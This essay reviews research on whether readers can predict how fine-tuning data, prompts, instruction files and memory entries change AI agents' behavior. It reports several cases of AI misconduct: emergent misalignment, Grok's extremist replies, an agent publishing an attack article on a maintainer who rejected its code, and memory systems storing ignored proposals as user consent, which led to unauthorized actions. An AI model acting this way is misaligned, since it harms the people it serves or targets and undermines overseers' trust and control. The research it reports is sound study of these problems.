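Researchers disagree about why narrow data has broad effects, and their explanations lead to different ways of forecasting them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes the data as evidence about the kind of author who would produce it, with training moving all the model's answers toward that author. If so, a reader could forecast the effects by asking what sort of person would write the text. The paper supports this account with a pattern of activations that four unrelated subjects share before fine-tuning.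 Removing the pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They found almost no similarity (−0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1) between the pattern behind misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice and the one in a model trained on insecure code. The disagreement is hard to settle because the two teams may have looked at different data. But in the experiment with formats, the same tastes had a much weaker effect when they were expressed as code, which suggests that asking about a text's author isn't enough to predict its effect.

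### The same shift from text in the context

Prompts, instruction files and memory entries don't change a model's weights, so fine-tuning is only a loose parallel. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced a broad shift in behavior from the context alone. They placed eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports before each of 64 questions. One version presented the advice as earlier questions and answers, followed by an empty space for the next answer, and the other presented it as excerpts from documents to consult.

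With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, misaligned answers were 30 percentage points more common after the finance examples than after the finance documents, and about 32 points more common in the sports version. After the documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap was nearly as large on the 35 of the 64 questions that had no connection with money or danger. For example, one question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the examples, the model recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt, whereas after the documents it recommended learning the language gradually and building a community. Another model scored the answers, and human raters who didn't know which version had produced each answer largely agreed with its scores (κ = 0.87).

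The shift occurred only when the text contained harmful content and invited the model to imitate it. When Liu and colleagues added an instruction to continue in the style of the documents, the misalignment rate rose from 0% to 68%. The same instruction after safe advice of the same length produced no misaligned answers. Layout mattered less. Across four formats, including XML and a plain transcript, the gap between examples and documents ranged from 51 to 68 points on questions chosen to bring out bad traits.

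In hindsight, this seems reasonable, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following could explain why harmful examples lead to harmful answers. Someone who knew that the advice would appear as examples might have expected the model to imitate it somewhat, though perhaps not when advising a lonely emigrant.

Readers would have found it harder to foresee which models would do this. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap. When the context included an instruction to continue the pattern, Gemini did so whether the reckless finance advice appeared as its own earlier answers or as output from a tool. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35% of the time when the advice appeared as its own answers, but less than 2% when it came from a tool. Gemini's gap also depended on which eight pieces of finance advice the researchers drew, ranging from 11 to 41 points over ten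 draws.

The rest of the context could also cancel the shift. In a test with explicit instructions to imitate the harmful text, 40% to 56% of Gemini's answers were misaligned, but none were when a system message marked the text as untrusted evidence.

Therefore, a person who understands all eight pieces of advice, and sees that they are reckless, cannot predict their effect without also knowing how the software will present them and which model will receive them.

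### Most instructions do roughly what they say

These experiments were mostly searches for surprises, and they don't show that prompts work at random. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. The exact figure is uncertain because the automatic checks agreed with people only about 96% of the time, but the models clearly did what they were told in nearly every case. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that documents containing reckless advice had almost no effect on Gemini's answers to other questions when the documents were presented as reference material.

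This suggests that a recent model will follow a short, explicit instruction most of the time if the instruction applies to every reply and doesn't compete with many others. A reader can predict this from the text alone and will usually be right.

A person can correctly predict how often a model will do something when given a text, and still not know how much the text changes that rate. Suppose a developer adds "Start with a summary" to a prompt, expecting summaries, and all 50 replies begin with one. The prediction was correct, but if the model would have written the summary 98% of the time anyway, the sentence raised the rate by at most 2 points. A developer who wants to shorten the prompt needs to know this, but can't learn it from those 50 replies alone.

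The high rate also covers only the behavior that the instruction names. Yang and colleagues checked 20 requirements for each task, so they would have missed any change outside that list. Someone who reads "Start with a summary" can be fairly sure of getting a summary, but the model's success at following the instruction helps little in predicting whether the rest of the reply will become shorter or leave out a warning it would otherwise have contained.

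## Do instruction files change agents in the way their authors expect?

Models usually do what a short, explicit instruction tells them, but a programmer who adds a line to an AGENTS.md file also wants the agent to fix more bugs, finish sooner or write code that fits the rest of the project. Several research teams have now run agents on the same tasks with and without such files, which most people who write the files probably never do. Like the studies of prompt writing, these collected no forecasts, so we can only infer what the writers expected from their files and the advice behind them.

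### What developers put in the files

Most instruction files describe the project and list commands for working on it. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites studies in which Claude Code's files mostly contained commands for building and running the program, details of how to write the code, and the overall architecture. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, collected the files of 12 Python projects. Eight included an overview of the code, and four of those went through the folders one by one. Across the test tasks, the files averaged 641 words and ranged from 24 to 2,003.

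The companies that make coding agents recommend instruction files, and many of their products have a command that makes the agent write one. The advice seems sensible because an agent starts work without knowing the project. An overview should keep it from opening the wrong folders, and a list of commands should keep it from guessing how to run the tests.

The instruction file for opshin, a compiler written in Python, includes the warning "the full test suite takes >20 minutes". Its author presumably expected an agent to run only the tests related to its change, and so to finish sooner with equally good code. The prediction about which tests the agent runs can be right even if the prediction about time and code quality is wrong.

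### More work, about the same success

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Qwen Code with an open model that has 30 billion weights, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini. This Codex is not the older model of the same name that the student programmers used. Some tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of 300 real problem reports from 11 popular projects, none of which has an instruction file. The others came from CTXbench, which the researchers built from 138 changes to the 12 less popular projects whose instruction files they had collected.

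Each agent tried every task once without an instruction file and once with a file that a model had written using the agent maker's recommended command. On CTXbench, it also tried each task with the developers' own file. An attempt solved the task if the changed program passed all the tests, which the agent didn't see. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Tasks | Instruction file | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen3 30B |
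|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | None | 59.9 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 31.1 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Written by a model | 58.7 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 32.4 |
| CTXbench | None | 73.2 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 45.7 |
| CTXbench | Written by a model | 65.2 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 47.1 |
| CTXbench | Written by developers | 70.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 53.6 |

Averaged over the agents, the model-written files lowered success by about half a point on SWE-bench Lite and two points on CTXbench, and neither change was significant. The developers' files raised success by 2.4 points, also not significantly (p = 0.21). That result is roughly compatible with anything from a loss of one point to a gain of six, so the study rules out a large average benefit for these agents and tasks, but not a gain of five points, which a team might well find worthwhile. The developers' files beat the model-written ones by about four points, a difference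 that chance would produce less often (p = 0.038).

The files made the agents do more work. Model-written files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXbench. The developers' files raised it by about 19% and led agents to take 3.3 more steps per task, where a step is one action such as running a command or editing a file.

Agents generally followed the files, so disobedience doesn't explain the missing benefit. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it did not. They used project-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file named them, and otherwise almost never. Agents with a file also ran more tests, searched more and read more, and this extra work is probably a large part of the extra cost.

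The overviews were mainly supposed to help agents find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by counting the steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the developers had changed in their own solution. The overviews did not meaningfully reduce this number for any agent. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly longer, because it ran several commands to find the instruction file and then read it, sometimes more than once, although the text was already in its context. An author probably would not have expected this extra searching.

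One reason may be that the files repeat what the agent can read elsewhere. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the projects, model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. They left Claude Code out of this test because of its cost. So the same file can help in a project with no other documentation and do nothing in a well-documented one, and its author can't tell which from the text alone.

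The researchers also removed one kind of content at a time from the model-written files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Without the section on testing, the cost per task fell by 21% on CTXbench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite. Success fell by 1.5 points on CTXbench and rose by 3.4 on SWE-bench Lite, and both changes could be due to chance. People might easily have predicted that the testing section would be the most useful.

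### What the agents were missing

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller experiment with more repeated runs on three Python projects, including opshin. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 tried 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 tried 17, three times each under three conditions. The agent had no instruction file in the first condition and always had the whole file in its context in the second. In the third, it got a hint to consult a set of reference pages, which it could open as needed.

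| Condition | Claude Code solved | Codex solved |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in the context | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages to open on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Khatri detected no benefit for correctness and estimates that any difference between conditions is below 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. These bounds describe this sample and are weaker than they sound, because only a few tasks could show an effect. Most were so easy or so hard that an agent solved them every time or never, whatever it had read. In Khatri's simulation, a real effect of 30 points reached significance only 57% of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

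Khatri looked closely at near misses, in which the agent's program failed only a few of the hidden tests. One task required a program to renew its login token before the token expired. The agent instead made the program retry after a failed login, and it passed 109 tests and failed one. Khatri had rated that project's instruction file excellent, but it did not prevent the mistake. In a follow-up on two such tasks, the real instruction files never turned a failure into a success. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill in designing and wiring up a solution, not knowledge of the project. He inspected only a handful of failures, but the explanation fits the results on overviews.

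The warning about opshin's slow tests did seem to work for one agent. Claude Code ran the full test suite 3.67 times per session without the file, 2.44 times with it and 1.67 times with the reference pages. Its average time fell from about 45 minutes without the file to 34 in both other conditions. This evidence is limited, since it covers a few tasks on one project and Khatri found the pattern only while looking for an explanation of the shorter times. Codex took about as long with the file as without it. Still, whoever wrote the warning would have been right to expect fewer full test runs from Claude Code, but wrong to expect it to stop them entirely.

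### Studies in which a file helped

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Codex finished tasks sooner when it had a project's AGENTS.md file. They ran it on 124 small tasks from ten projects, with and without the file. Each task was based on a change that developers had already made. With the file, the median time per task fell from 99 seconds to 70, and the median number of tokens the agent wrote fell by 17%.

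This is hard to reconcile with the results of Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that Codex, running a closely related model, used 20% more reasoning tokens when it had the developers' files. The tasks may explain part of the difference. Lulla and colleagues included only changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, and only instruction files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. They suggest that such a file reduces the agent's need to explore, but the agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested explored more with a file.

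Lulla and colleagues also didn't test whether the code was correct. They inspected 50 results by hand to check that the agent had done real work, which would catch an empty answer but not a subtle bug. A shorter run is an improvement only if the agent didn't skip something useful. Khatri suggests that studies disagree because a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or hopeless for another. This was true of six of his 15 shared tasks, but it can't fully explain the disagreement here, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex too.

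*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit from an instruction file. The researchers asked agents to add a function to four open-source web services whose existing code sent back data in a plain format. The instruction file included a rule to wrap the data in an outer layer labeled "data". With the rule, 117 of 120 runs produced working code in the wrapped format, compared with none of 120 without it. In a small project the researchers built, the rule worked in 60 of 60 runs, whether they put it in the instruction file or in the task.

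The difference from the other studies is mostly in what counts as success. Zhu and colleagues tested a rule that conflicted with the pattern in the existing code, and they counted a run as successful only if the agent followed the rule. Gloaguen and colleagues used tests that accept any working code, so a file that made an agent follow every project convention would not improve its score. They recommend using the files for conventions that the agent can't find in the existing documentation.

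Giving a code example in the desired style instead of a rule had an effect that would be hard to foresee. GPT-6 Sol copied the example's way of writing identification numbers in all 15 runs, and Sonnet 4.6 copied it in none. Yet Sonnet had been quicker than GPT-6 Sol to adopt that same style when the researchers changed examples in the project's own files. An author who had seen this would have had good reason to expect that an example would be enough for Sonnet.

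### Obeying a line and getting the result

These results suggest that it is easier to forecast whether an agent will obey a line than what obeying it will do to the outcome. A simple calculation shows why. If a line works only by changing one behavior, and that behavior helps equally in every run, then

change in success = (change in the share of runs that follow the line) × (success rate when following it − success rate when not)

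Suppose a line in an instruction file raises the share of runs that do what it says from 10% to 90%, and doing it raises the success rate by 3 percentage points. The line then raises the success rate by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points. The average gain from the developers' files was also 2.4 points, which Gloaguen and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero with 138 tasks and four agents. So an author can be right that the agent will obey and still see no difference in the results. An author can tell a good deal from a plain rule about how behavior will change, but almost nothing about how much the change will help. To judge that, they need to know why the agent fails on the project's tasks.

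Following an instruction file can even be harmful. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another, such as printing messages versus logging them. The agents followed the outdated file in 90% of their choices, even when they had noticed the conflict, and their code passed the tests 89.4% of the time. When the researchers added a sentence to the user's own instruction file saying that the existing code takes precedence, the agents mostly followed the code and passed the tests every time.

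In both studies, written rules overrode existing code. Zhu and colleagues count that as success because their rule states what the developer now wants, while Xu and Wu count it as failure because theirs is out of date. The agent can't always tell whether a rule is current, and neither can a reader who sees only the file. A rule that had the expected effect when it was written may later do damage because the code around it has changed.

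It can also be hard to predict whether an agent will follow its instructions. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns a user's corrections into rules for later tasks. On one of its benchmarks, three models still had violation rates of 50% to 85% when given the relevant rules as text. When the system also checked the work and had the agent repair violations, the rates fell by about 15 percentage points, but in one of these settings the task score rose only from 78.2 to 78.5. The violation rates may be so high because users tend to correct things a model does wrong by default, whereas many instructions in an ordinary file describe what it would do anyway.

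Rearranging an instruction file may improve an agent's obedience less than the file's author expects. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied the file's size, the position of one instruction in it, whether it was split into several files, and whether files conflicted. None of these detectably changed how often an agent followed the instruction, and the design could rule out effects larger than about 6 points in the main comparisons. The kind of task made more difference. But the instruction was deliberately trivial, and an agent might be more likely to miss a rule with several steps or conditions in a long file.

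### System prompts that misfired

Two companies that build products on their own models have published accounts of system prompt changes that went wrong. Such companies seem best placed to predict the effects of a change, because they know the model, can run it as often as they like, and can test the change before users see it.

In April 2026, Anthropic prepared Claude Code for Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to write at length. Among other measures, the company added a line to the system prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company saw no drop in the evaluations it ran during several weeks of internal testing, and it released the line with the model on April 16.

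Users had been complaining since early March that Claude Code had become worse. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the length limits lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and on April 20 Anthropic removed the line that set them. That line can't have caused the earlier complaints, which Anthropic attributes to a lower default for how long the model reasons and to a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning. Anthropic also says the line hurt performance in combination with other changes to the prompt, so its effect might have been smaller in a different prompt.

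It was easy to predict that the line would make the model write less, but harder to predict its effect on coding. There was reason to worry, since Anthropic itself says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. Testing could have settled the question with the right evaluation and enough runs. If a model solves 70% of the tasks in an evaluation, reliably detecting a 3-point drop takes about 3,700 independent runs with the line and 3,700 without it. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs it used. It now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually.

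xAI's case is less clear. Its chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. Late on July 7, 2025, the company released an update to the software around the model, and Grok began to publish extremist replies, some of them with Nazi references that nobody had asked for. The Decoder reports that xAI blamed outdated instructions that had slipped back into the system prompt. They told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, and led it to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, including extremist ones.

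By this account, someone at xAI released a prompt without knowing what was in it, rather than misjudging the effect of a new line. The lines had roughly the effect their wording suggested, but the result depended on which posts Grok was replying to, and no reader could learn that from the prompt. xAI says it follows a standard procedure before releasing changes to Grok on X, but the procedure didn't stop this update, which stayed live for 16 hours. The company found the cause only after the replies were public, when it suspended Grok and investigated. In the thread quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI says it has removed the old code and will publish the system prompt.

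The company's account may be incomplete. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on July 8 that xAI had also deliberately told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. That instruction pointed in a similar direction to the old lines, and xAI has an obvious interest in blaming a software mistake rather than its own decision.

That month, when users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a controversial subject, it also sometimes searched X for the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, although no line in its system prompt told it to. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the company explained that the model had inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk. xAI then changed the system prompt to prevent this behavior.

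## Can an overseer who reads a memory entry forecast its effect?

An overseer who reads a memory entry often doesn't know whether the model will see it again. The agent or its memory software wrote the entry, and in each session the software selects which entries to show the model. Someone who adds a rule to an instruction file, by contrast, knows that the agent will have the rule in its context. Even when the model is shown a memory entry, the entry has an effect only if the model acts on it and the action changes the outcome.

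### From a saved sentence to a changed result

The software writes a memory entry, stores it (sometimes merging it with older entries) and retrieves it into the context of a later session. There the agent may act on the entry, and the action may have consequences. An overseer who opens the memory file sees the stored text and has to guess the later steps.

Take the entry "The user dislikes long test runs" again, with invented numbers. Suppose the software retrieves it in 40% of sessions, and in half of those the agent shortens its testing because of it. In 30% of the sessions with shortened tests, a bug gets through that the full tests would have caught. The share of sessions in which the entry lets a bug through is then

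0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06

If an overseer guesses 60%, 75% and 45% for the three steps, and each guess is 1.5 times the true rate, multiplying them gives 20%. That is more than three times the true overall rate, although none of the guesses looks absurd.

Multiplying the rates works only if each one applies to the sessions that got through the previous step, and an overseer will find that hard to judge by reading. The software probably retrieves this entry mostly for tasks that involve tests, and a shortened test run may do more harm in those sessions than in others. An overseer who estimated the 30% from ordinary sessions would then guess too low.

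Adding up the estimated effects of several entries is also a mistake. Two entries that both tell the agent to hurry may let through no more bugs together than either does alone. Deleting one then changes nothing, and the overseer may wrongly conclude that neither matters. An entry's effect can change without anyone editing the entry. If the instruction file requires a full test run, an entry telling the agent to hurry may have no effect until somebody deletes that requirement. Some systems retrieve a fixed number of entries, so deleting one lets another into the context. After a session with shortened tests, the agent may save a new entry saying that the user was happy with a quick check, which later sessions then retrieve.

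### What the agent wrote down

The overseer relies on the entry being a fair record of what happened, and often it isn't. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how memory systems record suggestions that a user ignores. (This is a different team from the one that asked GPT-4 about pork in Casablanca.) The study uses 160 scenarios in which a personal assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as accepting every invitation when the user's calendar is free. In one version, the user agrees. In another, the user doesn't respond to the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. In others, the user agrees only for certain people, or agrees and later changes the arrangement.

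The researchers replayed these conversations, spread over 18 sessions, to two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Each agent ran on two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-Flash. A model then checked the agents' memory and found that 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals saved there appeared as confirmed information or as facts about the user, depending on the agent and the model it ran on.

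This range covers only the ignored proposals that the agents saved to memory. The agents saved 22% to 65% of all ignored proposals, so 19% to 63% of the total became false statements about what the user had agreed to or wanted.

In one example from the researchers' separate test of LangMem, a memory system, an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities, and the user replied by asking when their passport would expire. LangMem saved the entry "Prefers author-narrated audiobooks over celebrity-narrated editions" and added that the user had once chosen such a book, which never happened. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four models in the test followed the supposed preference without checking. An overseer who read this entry could have forecast the purchase correctly and still seen no reason to delete it, because nothing in the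 entry shows that the user never expressed the preference.

The presence of an entry in OpenJarvis's memory doesn't show whether the user accepted the proposal either. Running on Qwen, OpenJarvis stored 41% of accepted proposals and 41% of ignored ones. On DeepSeek, it stored 28% and 29%. The presence of an entry is more informative with Hermes, which stored 89% of accepted and 65% of ignored proposals on Qwen, and 62% and 22% on DeepSeek.

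The agents also made different mistakes when arrangements changed. Hermes still had the outdated version in 27% of cases on Qwen and 47% on DeepSeek, while OpenJarvis almost never did. But when a user had agreed to something only for certain situations, OpenJarvis kept that limit in 4% to 11% of the entries it stored, compared with 59% to 73% for Hermes. An overseer therefore needs to know which agent wrote an entry to know which errors to look for.

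The conversations were artificial, and the researchers had to switch on OpenJarvis's memory, which is off by default. In real conversations it is often less clear whether the user agreed. Chen and colleagues looked at 395 assistant proposals from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Users explicitly accepted 7%, ignored 24%, and went along with 41% without saying yes. It is debatable whether going along with a proposal counts as agreeing to a standing rule, and someone who reads only the resulting entry won't know there was any doubt.

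False entries also changed the agents' behavior much less than their wording suggests. Switching memory on raised the share of ignored proposals that the agents carried out by 4 to 14 percentage points. If the whole increase came from proposals stored as facts, each such entry raised the chance of unauthorized action by roughly 14 to 32 points. An overseer who noticed a false entry and expected the agent to act on it every time would therefore have overestimated its effect.

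### In the store but not in the context

A-Mem, another system in the controlled part of the study, keeps conversations as linked notes. In 94% of cases, a model that read all the stored notes could tell whether the user had accepted a proposal. It could not tell in any case from the five notes that A-Mem retrieved for the later request.

According to the researchers, a short acceptance often has no words in common with the later request, so the search doesn't find it. In one scenario, the assistant had proposed handling returns to shops without asking for confirmation, and the user later wanted to return four scarves. A-Mem had stored the proposal and the user's response but retrieved neither. Three of the four models asked for confirmation whether or not the user had accepted the proposal, and Gemini went ahead in both cases. An overseer who read the full store would have expected the acceptance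 to change what the agent did, but the agent never saw it.

Ding and colleagues warn that a summary written months ago can override newer evidence because the search ranks it higher. A person reading both texts would see which is newer, but the ranking may not depend on the date.

A model may not follow an entry even when it is correct and in the context. In one scenario, the user agreed to have video switched on for future calls, but "for calls with Leah only". With the full conversation in context, three of the four models still set up a video call with the user's editor, Priya, without asking. DeepSeek mentioned the limit but ignored it. Across all the tests with the full conversation, 71% of the mistakes happened even though the evidence the agent needed was available.

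### How researchers decide that an agent used an entry

*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the steps after retrieval. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna worked through 500 real repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, one after the other, with each of three memory systems. MemGovern offers the agent a fixed library of cards about past bugs from public projects. Mem0 pulls facts out of the agent's earlier conversations and puts those that match the new task into the system prompt. TencentDB Agent Memory adds a block of general working principles, an index of past problems and a catalog of procedures to every call to the model. Mem0 ran in two slightly different setups, making four setups in total, and each ran four times, for 8,000 attempts in all.

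Another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, read the records. For each entry that had reached the agent's context, it judged whether the entry applied to the task, whether the evidence confirmed or contradicted it, and whether it contained anything new to the agent. It then rated the entry's influence and, if the agent had acted on the entry, the result.

The rules for influence are strict because an agent often does what an entry recommends for other reasons. Common advice such as "run the tests" doesn't count by itself. The entry must supply a specific fact or instruction that the agent had not already seen elsewhere, and the agent must then use it in an action such as a search or an edit. An action also counts if the agent credits the entry, or if the agent switches from its recorded plan to the entry's plan right after receiving the entry. An entry that the agent only mentions is labeled "referenced",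 and one whose preview the agent only uses to open the full text is labeled "selected".

Xu and colleagues give an example in which an entry says that a function needs a delay between repeated attempts to fetch data. The agent receives the entry at step 6 and adds the delay at step 7 without mentioning the entry. If the agent had noted at step 4 that the delay was missing and planned to add it, the entry had no influence. If it had only displayed the code at step 4, the judge counts the entry as acted on. If it had asked at step 4 whether a delay was needed, the influence is undetermined, because the record doesn't show whether the agent added the delay on its own or because of the entry. The entry and the action are the same in all three cases, so nobody could tell which case occurred from the entry and the finished code alone.

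The judge rates an action helpful only if there is evidence in the record that it moved the work forward. Passing the tests in general isn't enough. An action is harmful if the entry sent the agent to the wrong place or wasted its effort. If an entry both helped and harmed, the judge rates it harmful. The judge follows the consequences to the end of the attempt. This matters because the agent often didn't act on an entry right away. Of the entries it used, it acted on 52% only after the step at which it received them, and on 11% at least five steps later.

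### From 172,194 entries to 16 harmful ones

The table adds up the ratings for each memory system. Copies of an entry that was still in the agent's context don't count again.

| Rated entries | MemGovern | Mem0 | TencentDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the agent | 21,270 | 93,624 | 57,300 |
| Relevant to the task | 1,247 | 1,142 | 4,118 |
| Acted on | 112 | 281 | 321 |
| Helped | 84 | 194 | 143 |
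| Harmed | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| No effect, or effect unclear | 18 | 83 | 176 |

The agent acted on 714 of 172,194 entries, or about 0.4%. An overseer who always predicted that the agent wouldn't use an entry would have been right more than 99% of the time without reading any of them. Many of the entries were search previews, which the agent skims to choose what to open. It acted on 15% of the full MemGovern cards that it opened and 21% of the full TencentDB procedures. But even among relevant entries, it made no recorded use of 51% to 80%, depending on the setup. About half or more of these unused entries contained something new to the agent, so prior knowledge often doesn't explain why it didn't use them.

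The hypothetical entry that changes the result in 6% of sessions looks very powerful, since all the entries of a memory system together helped in between 3.7% and 7.1% of attempts in these runs.

Although the numbers are small, the ratings suggest that checking whether entries are true is a poor way for an overseer to find the harmful ones. Only 3 of the 16 harmful entries contradicted the evidence. Another 10 entries that contradicted the evidence helped, for example because the agent tried the suggested repair, saw it fail, and found the real cause that way. Deleting every false entry would have removed those 10 helpful entries and left 13 of the 16 harmful ones.

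Some entries had consistent effects. One card misled the agent on the same task in all four runs. It described a proposal to remove a shortcut for date searches in Django, a web framework, but the fix the project later accepted kept the shortcut and corrected its date limits. Someone who knew the project's history could have forecast that harm, though not from the card alone. Two other cards each helped with a task in two runs and hurt performance on the same task in one. Because the text, task and model were the same in each run, even a perfect forecast for those cards would have had to be a probability.

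These ratings don't measure how much difference an entry makes, because nobody repeated an attempt with only that entry removed. The researchers also have not measured how well the judge agrees with people. Without any memory, the agent solved 73.0% of the tasks, compared with 72.7% to 73.4% with memory. Of the attempts in which an entry helped, 68% were on tasks that the agent had solved in all four runs without memory, so an entry can help an agent without changing whether it succeeds.

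The rules probably also miss small influences spread across many actions. TencentDB's block of working principles reached the agent in 1,996 attempts, and the judge found it relevant in all of them but acted on in only nine. A principle such as "be thorough" might slightly affect many actions, but it rarely supplies a fact that the judge could trace to one of them. The low count may mean that such text has little effect, or that this method can't detect its effect.

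Entries can also have side effects that an overseer would be unlikely to look for. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that studies whether a new power plant or large consumer can connect to an electricity grid. It saves its simulation results and shows them to the model again. The results were correct, but the model began to present simulations from the same conversation as "historical studies", which made them sound like independent evidence. The developers added a warning to stop this. *Decision Context* (2026), about a system that stores corrections for agents, reports that an unnecessary rule can worsen output that needed no change.

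### The file behind MJ Rathbun

The best-known case of a memory file and a surprising action involves general attitudes, the kind of text for which the ratings are least accurate. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a 1,100-word article attacking him, and later posted an apology.

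The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for agents that work with little supervision. An OpenClaw agent starts each session by reading SOUL.md, a file that describes its character and that it may edit. After the attack, the agent's anonymous operator came forward and published the file, which The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's own account, reproduces in full. The file begins with "Your a scientific programming God!", followed by advice to have strong opinions, not to stand down when right, to "call things out" and to champion free speech. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" contains the instruction "Don't be an asshole.", a ban on leaking private information, and a statement that everything else is "fair game".

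The operator claimed to have told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, but not to attack anyone. They also said they hadn't read the article beforehand. Most of their messages were a few words long. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" and apologized to Shambaugh.

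Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an agent. He thinks the agent probably acted alone because the code, the attack and the apology came in one continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, and because the articles involved too much research too quickly for a human. But he notes that the operator is anonymous, that there are no logs beyond the agent's public actions on GitHub, and that the published file could be made up. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints his post and includes the word "Allegedly" in the incident's title.

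Shambaugh's odds affect any lesson about forecasting because they include a 25% chance that a person caused the attack, in which case the lines of the file explain little or nothing. The other 75% covers both the possibility that the operator wrote a combative file and the attack was a predictable result, and the possibility that the agent gradually rewrote its own file. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere between these two.

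He writes of the file that "the most remarkable thing about this document is how unremarkable it is", because it contains none of the tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training. But he also finds it "easy to see" how an agent with such beliefs would write a rant about someone who rejected its code. If he had read the file the week before, he would probably have found it unremarkable and not predicted the rant.

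People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Someone explaining the attack picks the lines that fit it, like "Don't stand down", and passes over the ones that don't. The same file also contains "charm over cruelty" and "Brevity is mandatory", which are hard to reconcile with a long personal attack. A reader who didn't know the outcome would have had no obvious way to tell which lines the model would follow. Even afterwards, readers disagree about which lines led to the attack. A blogger whom Shambaugh quotes suspects the lines about being a god and about free speech, but calls the file as a whole "very tame".

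Showing that the attack was predictable from the file also requires knowing how often agents with similar files had their code rejected and did nothing. Shambaugh calls the case the first of its kind. If many agents run on similar files, a person who predicted an attack from each file would almost always have been wrong, however reasonable that prediction seems for MJ Rathbun.

The operator didn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had entered the file or last changed, although the file told the agent to inform its user of any change. Those dates would have helped most, because without them nobody can compare the agent's behavior before and after a line appeared. The operator had also switched between models from several companies while using the same file.

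Nobody appears to have rerun the rejection with and without the suspicious lines. Without that test, Shambaugh's account of how the file contributed is a plausible explanation of a single event, and the file may have raised the chance of such an attack a lot or hardly at all.

### What earlier experiments suggest about overseers

There appears to be no published experiment in which people read memory entries and forecast what an agent will do with them. The closest work is *MemoSync* (2026), a paper about software that lets developers and agents manage memory together. In its preparatory study, 12 developers went through the logs, stored memory and code of a recent project with a researcher. They discussed, among other things, which memories the agent might have used at particular points and whether they could tell which memory it was acting on. These sessions were already over, so the developers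 could look up what happened next.

*Lessons from Luck* (2026) tests how one saved lesson affects an agent's choice between two tools. The researchers keep the rest of the context fixed and replace the lesson with one from a run with the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a planted instruction to use the worse tool. A new session of the same model then reads the text. This design could be adapted to study overseers without much difficulty. Researchers could show people the same text, ask for the probability that the model will call each tool first, and score the answers against the model's choices.

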